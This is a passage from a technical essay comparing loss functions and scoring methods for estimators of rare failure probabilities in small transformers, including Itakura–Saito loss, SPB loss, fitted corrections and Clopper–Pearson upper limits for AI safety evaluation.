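which is lowest when ln p̂ = E[ln p]. The best report is now the geometric mean, exp(E[ln p]). This is never higher than the arithmetic mean, and it can be far lower. Squared log error is therefore not proper.

For example, a forecaster might give equal odds to p = 10⁻⁹ and p = 10⁻⁵.

| Report | Expected Itakura–Saito loss | Expected squared log error |
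|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ (arithmetic mean) | 3.9 | 36.5 |
| 10⁻⁷ (geometric mean) | 49 | 21.2 |

The arithmetic mean is the right estimate to use when planning for failures, because it is the probability, given the forecaster's beliefs, that the next random input produces the event. Over a billion inputs, this forecaster should expect about 5,000 failures, whereas using the geometric mean would give 100. Unlike geometric means, arithmetic means can also be added. If a model has several mutually exclusive bad outputs, the expected probability of getting any of them is the sum of the separate means.

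The geometric mean suits someone who wants to know roughly how rare an event is and considers a factor of ten equally bad in either direction. It is much less sensitive to unlikely possibilities than the arithmetic mean. A forecaster who is 99% sure that p = 10⁻⁹, but gives a 1% chance to p = 10⁻⁵, has an arithmetic mean of about 10⁻⁷ and a geometric mean of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹. The arithmetic mean is better for a safety decision, but the geometric mean better describes what the forecaster thinks is going on. *Prediction in logarithmic distance* (2017) develops a theory of prediction for positive quantities based on squared log error.

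A loss that doesn't suit the quantity being estimated can make a useless forecaster look skilled. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset's value. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the values and always reported the true mean. A "pessimist" always answered 0.05 and an "optimist" always answered 5. The statistician won easily under squared error, but the pessimist won narrowly under absolute error and by a wide margin under absolute error divided by the true value. The optimist won when the absolute error was divided by the forecast instead.

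### Why the asymmetry is unavoidable

Under mild smoothness conditions, a loss is proper only if it has the form

φ(p) − φ(p̂) − φ′(p̂)(p − p̂),

where φ is a convex function. Gneiting credits this theorem to Savage. Statisticians call such losses Bregman functions. The formula measures how far the curve φ at p lies above the tangent drawn at p̂. Choosing φ(p) = p² gives squared error, and φ(p) = −ln p gives Itakura–Saito loss. The curve −ln p is very steep near 0, so a tangent drawn at an estimate that is far too low misses the curve by a wide margin.

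Gneiting also lists all the homogeneous Bregman functions on positive numbers. A loss is homogeneous if multiplying p and p̂ by the same number c multiplies the loss by a fixed power of c. That power is 0 when the loss depends only on the ratio p̂/p, and the only such losses on the list are Itakura–Saito loss and its constant multiples. *Algorithms for nonnegative matrix factorization with the beta-divergence* (2010) makes the same point about a narrower family of losses.

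Wu and Hilton chose Itakura–Saito loss because it is proper and depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. No other loss meets both requirements, so accepting them means penalizing underestimates much more than overestimates.

This makes it harder to interpret the loss that Parulekar and Liu proposed, which they describe as proper, nearly independent of scale and adjustable in its asymmetry. They remove the dependence on scale by multiplying each target's loss by a power of its reference probability. At their symmetric setting, and ignoring a small shift that keeps the loss finite at 0, the result is

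2(√(p̂/p) + √(p/p̂) − 2).

They argue that the weights do no harm, because the loss is still lowest when each estimate equals its reference. That is correct, but it is also true of squared log error. For a forecaster who is unsure about p, the best report under this formula is E[√p]/E[1/√p]. In the example with equal odds this is 10⁻⁷, the same as the geometric mean, which is the best report under squared log error. Gneiting proved that, in general, weights that depend on the true value change which report is best. The symmetric version may still be a sensible way to compare estimators.

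### What a constant guess scores

The approximate loss of Wu and Hilton's baseline, the best single answer for all the targets in a distribution, is easy to derive.

Suppose that ln p is spread evenly between ln 10⁻⁹ and ln 10⁻⁵, a range of width L = 4 ln 10 ≈ 9.21. Under squared log error, the best constant is the geometric mean of the targets, 10⁻⁷. Its loss is the variance of an even spread:

L²/12 ≈ 7.07.

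Under Itakura–Saito loss, the best constant is the arithmetic mean,

(10⁻⁵ − 10⁻⁹)/L ≈ 1.09 × 10⁻⁶.

The average of p/p̂ is then exactly 1 and cancels the −1 in the formula. What remains is the logarithm of the arithmetic mean divided by the geometric mean:

ln(1.09 × 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻⁷) ≈ 2.38.

The baselines that Wu and Hilton report, averaged over the eight distributions, are close to these values.

| Targets | Itakura–Saito loss of the best constant | Squared log error of the best constant |
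|---|---|---|
| Even spread, calculated | 2.38 | 7.07 |
| One-layer model | 2.49 | 6.47 |
| Two-layer model | 2.59 | 6.87 |
| Four-layer model | 2.62 | 6.98 |

A slight excess of rare targets would explain most of the difference for the two larger models. If targets were about 1.7 times as dense at the rare end as at the common end, with a smooth change in between, the calculated values would be 2.58 for Itakura–Saito loss and 6.96 for squared log error. Baselines for individual distributions vary more, from 1.9 to 3.0 for Itakura–Saito loss and from 5.2 to 9.1 for squared log error.

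On this benchmark, an average Itakura–Saito loss of about 2.5 means that the estimates are no more useful than using the same well-chosen number every time. A loss of 1.5 is a modest improvement. An estimator would get that score if all its estimates were 11 times too high, or all were 3.8 times too low.

Squared log error is easier to convert to a factor, because its square root is a typical error in ln p̂. The baseline's squared log error of 7.07 gives a typical error of 2.66, or a factor of 14. A squared log error of 3 corresponds to a factor of 5.7.

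### Noise in the reference

The reference probabilities contain sampling error, which affects the two losses differently. Economists have the same problem when they score volatility forecasts, because they cannot observe the variance of an asset's return on a given day and must use a noisy proxy such as the squared return. Patton (2007), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, showed which losses still rank forecasts correctly when the proxy is right on average.

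Itakura–Saito loss is one of them. Let R be a noisy reference with mean p. The expected loss of an estimate p̂ is

p/p̂ + ln p̂ − E[ln R] − 1.

The noise affects only E[ln R], which is the same for every estimator, so it raises all the expected scores equally without changing their order. Under squared log error, the best estimate is exp(E[ln R]), which is lower than p. With squared daily returns, an extremely noisy reference, Patton found that the forecasts that minimise some common losses in expectation can be as low as a quarter of the true variance or as high as three times it.

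The distortion is much smaller for the transformers, because most of their references are based on many hits. For a token with p = 10⁻⁸ and about 43 expected hits, the estimate with the lowest expected squared log error is about 1% below p. The distortion is larger for p near 10⁻⁹, but the guarantee for Itakura–Saito loss also fails there, because the way targets are selected makes the references too high on average.

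Noise also means that even an estimator that returned every true probability exactly would have a nonzero loss. With an even spread of targets, its average Itakura–Saito loss would be roughly 0.01 and its average squared log error roughly 0.03, both much smaller than the baselines' losses.

Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark (2020), in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, showed that two losses can both be protected from noise and still rank the same forecasts in contradictory orders. Protection from noise is therefore not enough to determine which loss to use.

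### Noise in the estimate

A proper loss gives a forecaster a reason to report the mean of its beliefs about p. It does not also favour unbiased estimators, because propriety concerns uncertainty about p when the report is fixed. An estimator is unbiased if its random answers p̂ average out to p over many runs with p fixed.

*A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (Pfau, 2025) shows that the expected loss of a randomly varying estimate is exactly the sum of a bias term and a variance term. The bias term is the loss of a central value, which depends on the function φ that defines the loss. For squared error, the central value is the ordinary mean. For Itakura–Saito loss, it is the harmonic mean, 1/E[1/p̂], so the bias term is 0 only when the harmonic mean of the estimates equals p. The harmonic mean of a varying estimate is always below its arithmetic mean, so an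 unbiased estimator, whose arithmetic mean is p, counts as too low under Itakura–Saito loss.

Log-normal estimates show how large the effect can be. Suppose that ln p̂ is normally distributed with standard deviation s, and that p̂ has the correct mean, p. Then ln p̂ has mean ln p − s²/2, and E[p/p̂] = e^(s²). If someone multiplies every estimate by a constant c, the expected Itakura–Saito loss is

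e^(s²)/c + ln c − s²/2 − 1.

The expected loss is lowest at c = e^(s²). Multiplying the estimates by this factor reduces the expected loss from e^(s²) − s²/2 − 1 to s²/2, but makes the estimates too high on average.

| s | Typical error as a factor, e^s | Best multiplier, e^(s²) | Loss of the unbiased estimator | Loss after multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
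| 1.5 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 55 | 52 | 2.0 |

At s = 1.19, where a typical error is a factor of 3.3, the unbiased estimator has a loss of 2.4. It does no better than a constant guess, even though its estimates carry a lot of information about each target. Multiplying every estimate by 4.1 would reduce its loss to 0.7.

Under squared log error, the best multiplier is smaller, e^(s²/2). It makes the median estimate equal to p and reduces the expected loss from s² + s⁴/4 to s².

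The correction for Itakura–Saito loss is consistent with the loss being proper. Suppose a forecaster sees one estimate p̂, knows s, and beforehand considered every value of ln p equally plausible. After seeing the estimate, the forecaster's beliefs about ln p are centred on ln p̂ + s²/2 with standard deviation s, and the mean of p under those beliefs is p̂ · e^(s²). A forecaster who reports an unbiased estimate unchanged ignores the fact that most log-normal estimates fall below their mean. A forecaster who also knew that no target exceeds 10⁻⁵ would use a smaller multiplier for high estimates.

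Ordinary averaging can be better than averaging reciprocals for combining repeated runs, even under Itakura–Saito loss. *Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences* (2022) shows that ordinary averaging of predictions can change the bias term arbitrarily, while averaging them in a transformed space leaves it unchanged. For Itakura–Saito loss, the transformed average is the harmonic mean. But if the runs are unbiased, ordinary averaging removes the bias term. With s = 1, the ordinary average of many runs approaches p, whereas their harmonic mean approaches 0.37p.

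In practice, variation between targets matters more than variation between runs. Parulekar and Liu ran their splitting method and Quadratic Logit Decomposition five times on each of 264 targets. For each combination of model and distribution, the median standard deviation between runs was at most 0.10 on a log10 scale, while the standard deviation between targets was at least 0.6. The variation between runs alone would justify a multiplier of only about 1.05.

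A similar calculation applies to a set of targets, using the error on a randomly chosen target instead of the error on a random run. If the errors were log-normal with that spread of 0.6, and the median estimate were correct, multiplying every estimate by about 2.6 would give the lowest average Itakura–Saito loss. An estimator that tends to overestimate needs a smaller multiplier. Wu and Hilton fitted a formula that includes a multiplier to each method's outputs before scoring them, so their published losses already account for this correction.

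### Intervals and rankings

Some estimators return an interval as well as a single number, and a tester can count how often the interval contains the reference probability. A 95% interval should contain it about 95% of the time. This check detects overconfidence, which neither of the ratio losses measures, but it ignores the width of the intervals. For example, the interval from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ contains the reference for every target in the benchmark, so an estimator could return it each time without running the network.

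Coverage is also more sensitive to noise in the reference. If p = 10⁻⁹, a reference estimated from 2³² runs would fall outside an interval of 10% either side of the true value about four times in five. A tester would have to widen the intervals to allow for sampling error in the reference, or check coverage only on targets with many hits.

Scoring an upper limit directly avoids the problem with width. Gneiting describes losses for which the best report is a chosen percentile of the forecaster's beliefs, and one version uses logarithms. For the 95th percentile, the loss is 0.05 ln m if the limit is too high by a factor m, and 0.95 ln m if it is too low by the same factor. A limit ten times too high has a loss of 0.12, and one ten times too low has a loss of 2.2. An estimator can't score well by always giving a very high limit, because the loss keeps growing as the limit rises. This score would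 suit a developer who wants assurance that a failure is rarer than some threshold, but it gives little information about how good the estimator's best guess is.

Rank correlation measures how well an estimator orders the targets from rarest to most common, which is useful for deciding which of several possible failures to investigate first. It ignores the size of the estimates, so an estimator that returned 1,000 times the true probability for every target would have a perfect rank correlation of 1. Its Itakura–Saito loss would be 5.9, more than twice that of the constant guess, which does not rank the targets.

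## Estimates of zero and the unequal costs of error

Both ratio-based losses are infinite for an estimate of 0, because Itakura–Saito loss divides by p̂ and squared log error takes the logarithm of p̂. A single estimate of 0 among 256 targets therefore makes an estimator's average loss infinite, the same as if it had returned 0 every time.

### Where zeros come from

A sampling method returns 0 when none of its samples produces the event. With importance sampling, this depends on how well the search works. Parulekar and Liu found that Wu and Hilton's two importance samplers often returned 0 for the rarest tokens. Yang and colleagues tested a method by Dorman and colleagues that explores possible responses through small local changes. None of its samples produced events with verified probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, probably because local changes rarely lead from one isolated group of responses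 to another. Other methods need examples of the event before they can start. Angell and colleagues, for example, build their sampler from examples of the harmful behaviour, and finding those examples may itself be a rare-event problem.

A nonzero estimate is of little use if it is far too low. Parulekar and Liu's splitting method multiplies a series of positive fractions, so it does not naturally return 0, but its estimate depends on the distribution it fits to the model's activations. In a test on 12 tokens with hexadecimal inputs, fitting a normal distribution gave estimates at least 1,000 times too low for 11 tokens. The heavier-tailed distribution that Parulekar and Liu normally use gave an estimate that far below the true value for one token.

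### Correcting the estimates before scoring them

Wu and Hilton dealt with zeros by transforming every estimate x into

a·x^c + b

before scoring it. They chose a, b and c separately for each method and input distribution, to give the lowest loss against the reference probabilities. To limit overfitting, they used leave-one-out cross-validation. This means setting one target aside, fitting the three constants to the others, scoring the corrected estimate for the missing target, and repeating the process for every target.

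The correction turns every estimate of 0 into the constant b, so these estimates all lie on one horizontal line in a plot of corrected estimates. The best b is roughly an average of the reference probabilities of the targets that received a zero. It is close to their arithmetic mean under Itakura–Saito loss and to their geometric mean under squared log error, for which Wu and Hilton made separate fits. If naive sampling returned 0 for every target, the correction would therefore replace its estimates with roughly the best constant guess.

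The other two constants can correct much larger errors. If an estimator always returned 1,000 times the true probability, setting a to 1/1,000 would make it perfect. If it returned √p, so that an event with p = 10⁻⁹ got an estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, setting c to 2 would correct it exactly. Neither estimator would be useful to a developer who had only the raw output.

Suppose an estimator returns the exact probability when p is above 10⁻⁷ and 0 when it is below. On evenly spread targets, half of its answers are zeros. The correction replaces these with about 2 × 10⁻⁸, and the average Itakura–Saito loss is about 0.4, compared with 2.4 for the best constant guess. Some of this improvement comes from the estimator, since its zeros do indicate that the event is rare. But the value 2 × 10⁻⁸ came from the reference probabilities.

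The correction is a reasonable way to test whether a new method's output contains any information about p, which is a sensible first question. It does not measure how close the method's uncorrected estimates are to p. Parulekar and Liu object that a developer estimating the probability of a new failure would have no reference values for fitting the correction. Cross-validation doesn't answer this objection, because each fit still uses the reference values for all the other targets, which come from the same model and inputs.

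A developer could try to learn the constants from events common enough to count. That might work for a and c if the method's bias stayed the same as events became rarer, but it would not work for b, because the right replacement for a zero depends on how rare the remaining events are.

### A loss that is finite at zero

Parulekar and Liu changed the loss instead of the estimates. Their Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss for one target is

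∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = p̂,

multiplied by p^(α − 2 − γ). The score for a set of targets is the ordinary average of these products.

The integral adds up a penalty along the path from the true probability p to the estimate. At each point t, the penalty is the distance from p times the weight (t + ε)^(−α). The weight is highest near 0, so an underestimate has a larger loss than an overestimate that misses p by the same amount. Raising α makes the weight steeper and increases the penalty for underestimates. The shift ε keeps the weight finite at t = 0, so an estimate of zero has a finite loss.

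The factor in front of the integral controls how the weight of an error depends on the event's rarity. Without a shift, the integral for a given relative error is proportional to p^(2 − α), and multiplying by p^(α − 2) cancels this dependence exactly. A positive γ gives extra weight to rare targets. At γ = 1, the same relative error counts ten times as much on an event that is ten times rarer.

With α = 2, ε = 0 and γ = 0, the factor in front is 1 and the loss is

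∫ (1/t − p/t²) dt = ln(p̂/p) + p/p̂ − 1,

which is Itakura–Saito loss.

To see what happens at α = 1.5, take an estimate that is too high by a factor m and substitute t = pu. With no shift and γ = 0, the loss becomes

∫ (u − 1)u^(−α) du, from 1 to m.

For an estimate too low by the same factor, substituting t = p/u gives

∫ (u − 1)u^(α − 3) du, from 1 to m.

The two are equal when −α = α − 3, which gives α = 1.5. At this value, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor receive the same penalty. For a factor of ten, the penalty is 2.96.

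Because SPB loss needs no fitted correction, it also shows how much the estimators' scores had depended on that correction. At α = 1.5, answering 10⁻⁷ for every target in an evenly spread set gives an average loss of 4.6. The lowest average that Parulekar and Liu report for any of four estimators on any of the three transformers is 17.3. By this loss, the raw estimates are therefore worse than a single guess in the middle of the range.

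### What a zero costs

The shift makes SPB loss only approximately scale-neutral. Parulekar and Liu prove that the shift changes the loss by at most a chosen percentage, as long as no estimate is off by more than a chosen factor. Their value of ε = 3.5 × 10⁻¹² at α = 1.5 limits the change to 5% when estimates are off by up to a factor of ten. The theorem does not cover an estimate of zero, which is too low by an infinite factor.

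Setting p̂ = 0 in the integral gives the cost of a zero, which Parulekar and Liu do not report. At α = 1.5 and γ = 0, it is approximately

2√(p/ε) − 4.

The table also includes α = 2, with a smaller shift of 3.3 × 10⁻¹³ and a cost of approximately p/ε − ln(p/ε).

| True probability p | Cost of a zero at α = 1.5 | Cost of a zero at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 30 | 3,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 330 | 300,000 |
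| 10⁻⁵ | 3,400 | 30 million |

An estimate of 0 is 100% too low in every row, but its loss is over 100 times as large at the top of the benchmark's range as at the bottom when α = 1.5, and 10,000 times as large when α = 2. The loss was designed to accommodate estimates of zero, but it is far from scale-neutral for them, though it is scale-neutral for moderate errors.

In effect, the loss treats a zero as an estimate of about ε, which is roughly 290 times too low when p = 10⁻⁹ and nearly three million times too low when p = 10⁻⁵. Penalizing zeros more heavily for more common targets is defensible, because missing a fairly common event is a worse failure than missing a very rare one, but it gives the most common targets most of the influence on a benchmark for rare events. If an estimator returned 0 for every target in an evenly spread set, the quarter with p above 10⁻⁶ would account for 69%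 of its loss at α = 1.5 and 90% at α = 2.

A few zeros can also account for most of an average loss. Parulekar and Liu say that Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) avoids zeros, but at α = 2 its average loss on hexadecimal inputs to the two-layer model is about 14,600, compared with 5 or less on four of the other seven distributions. QLD uses 4.3 billion pairs, so its lowest positive estimate is 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Positive estimates alone could not produce both this loss and the loss of 66 at α = 1.5, so QLD must have returned 0 at least once. One zero for a token with p near 8 × 10⁻⁷ would account for almost all of the average.

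Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude. Their main comparisons between QLD and their own method held over nearly all of that range. The importance samplers' losses fell steeply as ε grew, and their position relative to the other methods changed at the largest values. This agrees with the formula, under which increasing ε 10,000-fold reduces the loss from a zero by a factor of up to about 100 at α = 1.5. However, they report averages over all targets, so the results do not separate zeros on common events from those on rare ones.

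If ε were a fixed fraction of each target's p, the penalty for a zero would not depend on the target's rarity. With ε = p/1,000 and α = 1.5, the penalty would be 59 at any p. Testers would still have to choose the fraction, but they could explain the choice plainly, as treating a zero like an estimate 1,000 times too low.

Yang and colleagues avoid choosing a penalty for zeros by using a measure they call quantile log error. They repeat each estimate many times and report the distance from p, in orders of magnitude, that includes 95% of the runs. For events with probability below 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2 Small, their sampler's error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of 16, with 128 samples per estimate after training. The worst 5% of runs don't affect the score, so a method can return 0 in up to one run in 20 without penalty. If it returns 0 more often, its error is infinite. Naive sampling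 needs about 3/p samples per estimate to keep zeros within that 5% limit.

### Who should choose the asymmetry

Itakura–Saito loss penalizes an estimate ten times too low 4.8 times as heavily as one ten times too high. That ratio follows from the loss's formula, not from a judgment about how much harm each error does in practice. SPB loss makes the ratio adjustable through a parameter, α. Parulekar and Liu suggest picking the smallest error that matters, deciding how much more heavily to penalize an underestimate of that size than an overestimate, and then solving for α. For an error of a factor of ten, a ratio of 100 gives α = 3.

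They also suggest ranges for four uses and tested one setting from each. For each tested setting, the last column of this table shows the report with the lowest expected loss for the forecaster from the discussion of proper losses, who gives equal odds to p = 10⁻⁹ and p = 10⁻⁵. That report is E[p^(α − 1 − γ)]/E[p^(α − 2 − γ)].

| Use | Suggested α | Suggested γ | Tested setting (α, γ) | Forecaster's best report |
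|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing methods | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5, 0 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Product safety | 1.7 to 2.2 | 0 | 2, 0 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Stress tests on the rarest events | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 2, 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Catastrophic-risk audit | 3 to 6 | 1 to 2 | 4, 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

In the stress-test setting, the extra weight on rare targets makes the forecaster concentrate on the possibility that p = 10⁻⁹, so the best report is 2,500 times lower than the mean of the forecaster's beliefs. This is the wrong incentive for someone looking for hidden dangers. In the audit setting, α and γ happen to cancel in the factor in front of the integral, so the loss is proper.

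The audit setting has a different weakness. At γ = 2, an event with p = 10⁻⁹ gets 100 million times the weight of one with p = 10⁻⁵ for the same relative error. If the targets are evenly spread, about 70% of the total weight falls on the 7% with only five to eight hits in the reference sample, which have the noisiest reference probabilities.

The argument for a high α is that underestimating a catastrophic failure may lead a developer to release a dangerous model, while overestimating it usually leads to extra checking. Parulekar and Liu accordingly regard QLD's tendency to overestimate as a useful hedge in an audit. The objection is that a method can then do well just by guessing high. For any α above 2, with γ = 0 and no shift, the cost of an overestimate can never exceed

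1/((α − 1)(α − 2)).

At α = 4, this limit is 1/6, the same loss as for an estimate 1.5 times too low. An estimator that was within a factor of two on every target, and too low on half of them, would have an average loss of 0.46. That is higher than the loss from answering 1 every time, which would mean claiming that every event was certain. Raising γ would change the weight of each target but not which estimate had the lower loss on it.

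The next table gives the average loss for four constant answers on evenly spread targets, with γ = 0. The third answer is the 95% upper limit on p after 65,536 naive samples with no hits.

| Answer for every target | α = 1.5 | Itakura–Saito loss (α = 2) | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 with ε = 3.5 × 10⁻¹² | infinite | infinite without a shift |
| 10⁻⁷ | 4.6 | 9.9 | 12,000 |
| 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 88 | 5.2 | 0.17 |
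| 1 | 14,000 | 15 | 0.17 |

At α = 4, the loss is almost the same for a limit of about 1 in 20,000 as for an estimate of 1. Any score published at such a high α should therefore appear beside the score for always answering 1.

The people who would be harmed by a failure, or who regulate such failures, are better placed to choose the asymmetry than the people who design estimators. They can also apply it after the estimate is made. A developer who wants a tenfold safety margin can multiply an accurate estimate by ten. QLD's margin comes from a doubtful independence assumption, and its size on a new target is unknown. An α between 1.5 and 2 seems more useful for comparing methods, with the safety margin left to whoever makes the decision.

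### Reporting an upper limit instead

An estimator with no hits could report an upper limit on p instead of 0. The Clopper–Pearson method gives such a limit for any number of hits k in n independent runs. The limit is the value of p at which k or fewer hits would occur with a chosen small probability, such as 5%. With no hits and a probability of 5%, the limit is about 3/n, a rule that Eypasch and colleagues presented to surgeons.

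The difference matters when someone turns an estimate into a forecast. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses 9,000 responses per model and calculates the expected number of failures as p̂ times the number of queries. If a model had no failures in 9,000 independent responses, this formula would predict no failures for any number of queries. The upper limit on the failure rate would be 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, which allows more than 800,000 failures in 2.5 billion messages.

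*CORE-RL* (2026) applies Clopper–Pearson limits to systems trained by trial and error. It separates the choice of confidence level, which concerns the uncertainty left by a finite sample, from the choice of the highest acceptable failure probability. SPB loss has no such separation, because α builds the penalty for errors into the score.

Mixing upper limits with best guesses can make the reported probability fall when an estimator finds a failure. With 65,536 samples, an estimator that reported its upper limit only when it found no hits would give 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ after no hits and 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ after one. The consistent approach is to report a limit every time, which would be 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ after one hit. On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, these limits would be above the reference for every target. They would also be nearly the same for every target, so they would give almost no information about which events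 were rarer.

If a sample has no hits, the lower confidence limit stays at 0, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, and the upper limit falls slowly as the sample grows. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, by Kim, Gu and colleagues, considers models that are right 99.999% of the time. Showing that level of reliability at 95% confidence would take about 300,000 runs without a failure.

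Importance sampling doesn't easily solve this problem. If a sampler finds no failures in n draws, 3/n is an upper bound on how often that sampler produces a failure, not on p. Bounding p requires multiplying 3/n by the largest weight that any failure could have, including failures the sampler has never found. With token inputs, that weight may be far above 1.

Testing the steps of a task separately can give a much lower upper limit on the probability of success. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study dangerous tasks in which an AI agent must pass several milestones in order. Evaluators start the agent from a prepared state before each milestone and record whether it succeeds. Suppose the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, 40 failed attempts at the whole task would give an upper limit of about 9%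 on its success probability, whereas the 40 milestone failures give an upper limit of about 0.088⁴, or 6 × 10⁻⁵, on the chance of passing all four in one uninterrupted run.

The implications for repeated attempts depend on how much progress the agent keeps after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that if every failure sends the agent back to the start, the same record guarantees a chance of completing the task below 1% for up to 169 attempts at individual milestones. If the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, the guarantee covers only ten attempts.

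Both results assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in real use is never higher than in the test, whatever has happened before. This assumption cannot be checked from the test results. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which a hidden factor is present in a fraction r of campaigns, and the agent passes every milestone if it is present and none otherwise. Testing each of two milestones in a fresh campaign would give a success rate of r for each, which suggests a probability of r² for passing both, but the actual probability is r.

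## How the estimators scored on small transformers

Wu and Hilton compared four estimators on the three transformers, and Parulekar and Liu later added a fifth. The importance samplers did best in Wu and Hilton's study but worst in Parulekar and Liu's, even though both studies used the same models, input distributions and reference probabilities.

### The five estimators

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses gradients to approximate how much each token would raise the target's logit, which avoids running the model on every changed input. It then multiplies the token's original probability by e^(score/T), where the score is that approximation and T is the temperature, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Because ITGIS treats positions separately, it performs poorly when the target ranks first only if, say, the last two tokens match.

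Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores whole inputs and is designed to sample each input x with probability proportional to D(x) · e^(target logit/T). At each step of a random walk, it picks a position and uses the gradient there to propose a new token. The Alignment Research Center adapted this step from an algorithm that searches for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

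Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is a simple form of activation extrapolation. For each random input, it subtracts the highest logit from the target's logit. It then fits a normal distribution to these differences and estimates the probability that the difference reaches 0.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) first whitens the activations just before the logits, transforming them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It finds the shortest vector in this space that makes the target rank first, and splits every activation into a component along that direction and a remainder. It then pairs every component with every remainder and reports the fraction of pairs that produce the target. Hilton said the method grew out of an attempt to model the logits as Gaussian, which fit the tails poorly.

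Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), which Parulekar and Liu added, applies splitting to the last layer's activations. It scores each activation by the target's logit minus the highest other logit. It starts with 2,000 real activations, keeps the 40% with the highest scores and copies them until there are 2,000 again. Each copy then takes 900 small random steps, guided by a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, and the method rejects any step that takes the score below the current threshold. Each round multiplies the estimate by 0.4, so reaching 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds.

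### Scores after fitting

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates after applying the fitted correction, a·x^c + b. These are their average Itakura–Saito losses over the eight input distributions:

| Estimator | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

GLD barely improved on the best constant estimate. QLD did better, but both importance samplers beat it on every model. Giving QLD more samples didn't close the gap, because its accuracy levelled off below theirs. The results were broadly the same under squared log error.

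None of these scores is good in absolute terms. An estimator whose every answer was nearly ten times too high would get the lowest score, 1.37. Wu wrote that activation extrapolation "strongly beats" naive sampling, which overstates QLD's advantage. QLD's loss was 32% lower than the constant's on the one-layer model, but only 19% and 18% lower on the larger two.

ITGIS scored best on the one-layer model and MHIS on the other two. Alignment Research Center suggests this is because larger models are harder to approximate with a linear function and respond more to combinations of tokens, which ITGIS can't represent. This explanation fits how the two methods work, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

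The averages also hide large differences between input distributions. When Hilton presented the results, a listener asked why QLD's losses on the two-layer model were spread across almost the whole plot. Hilton answered that some distributions may be much easier than others.

### Scores without fitting

Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates with their SPB loss. These are the averages at its symmetric setting, α = 1.5:

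| Estimator | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| QLD | 67.3 | 53.7 | 47.0 |
| GA-AMLS | 17.3 | 50.8 | 27.6 |

At α = 2, underestimates cost far more, and QLD takes the lead from GA-AMLS.

| Estimator | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
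| QLD | 7.9 | 2,017 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

GA-AMLS has a lower loss than QLD on 20 of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution at α = 1.5, and on none at α = 2. The four exceptions at α = 1.5 are the hexadecimal and English inputs on the two larger models.

GA-AMLS and QLD nearly tie on the two-layer model mainly because of the hexadecimal inputs. GA-AMLS has a loss of 273 on those inputs and no more than 29 on any other distribution. Without them, its average loss would be 19 and QLD's would be 52. At α = 2, the hexadecimal inputs account for 93% of GA-AMLS's average on that model.

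QLD's bias is clearest on the one-layer model. Its average loss at α = 2, excluding hexadecimal inputs, is 5.1, the same as if every estimate were about 460 times too high. The best constant estimate scores about 2.5 under nearly the same loss. QLD's raw estimates are therefore less accurate than the best constant, although the fitted scores show that they contain information about which targets are rarer.

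### Why the two studies disagree

Three things changed between the studies. Parulekar and Liu dropped the fitted correction, changed the loss and repaired a bug in QLD.

QLD and GA-AMLS swap ranks only because of the new loss, since the two tables score the same estimates and differ only in the loss settings. QLD usually overestimates, which the loss penalizes lightly at α = 2. GA-AMLS is closer to the true probability on average but makes some severe underestimates, and a few of these are enough to give it a bad score.

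But the shape of the loss can't explain why the importance samplers fell to last place. If it did, they should have recovered at α = 2, where SPB loss is almost the same as Itakura–Saito loss, yet they fell further behind.

The fitted correction is a much better explanation. The example is again an estimator that returns the exact probability above 10⁻⁷ and 0 below it, tested on evenly spread targets.

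| Scoring method | This estimator | QLD's averages on the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Itakura–Saito loss after fitting | 0.4 | 1.7 to 2.2 |
| SPB loss, α = 1.5 | 64 | 47 to 67 |
| SPB loss, α = 2 | 33,000 | 8 to 2,017 |

Its estimates are the same in every row. After fitting, which turns its zeros into sensible estimates, it scores much better than QLD. Without fitting, it does about as well as QLD at α = 1.5 and far worse at α = 2.

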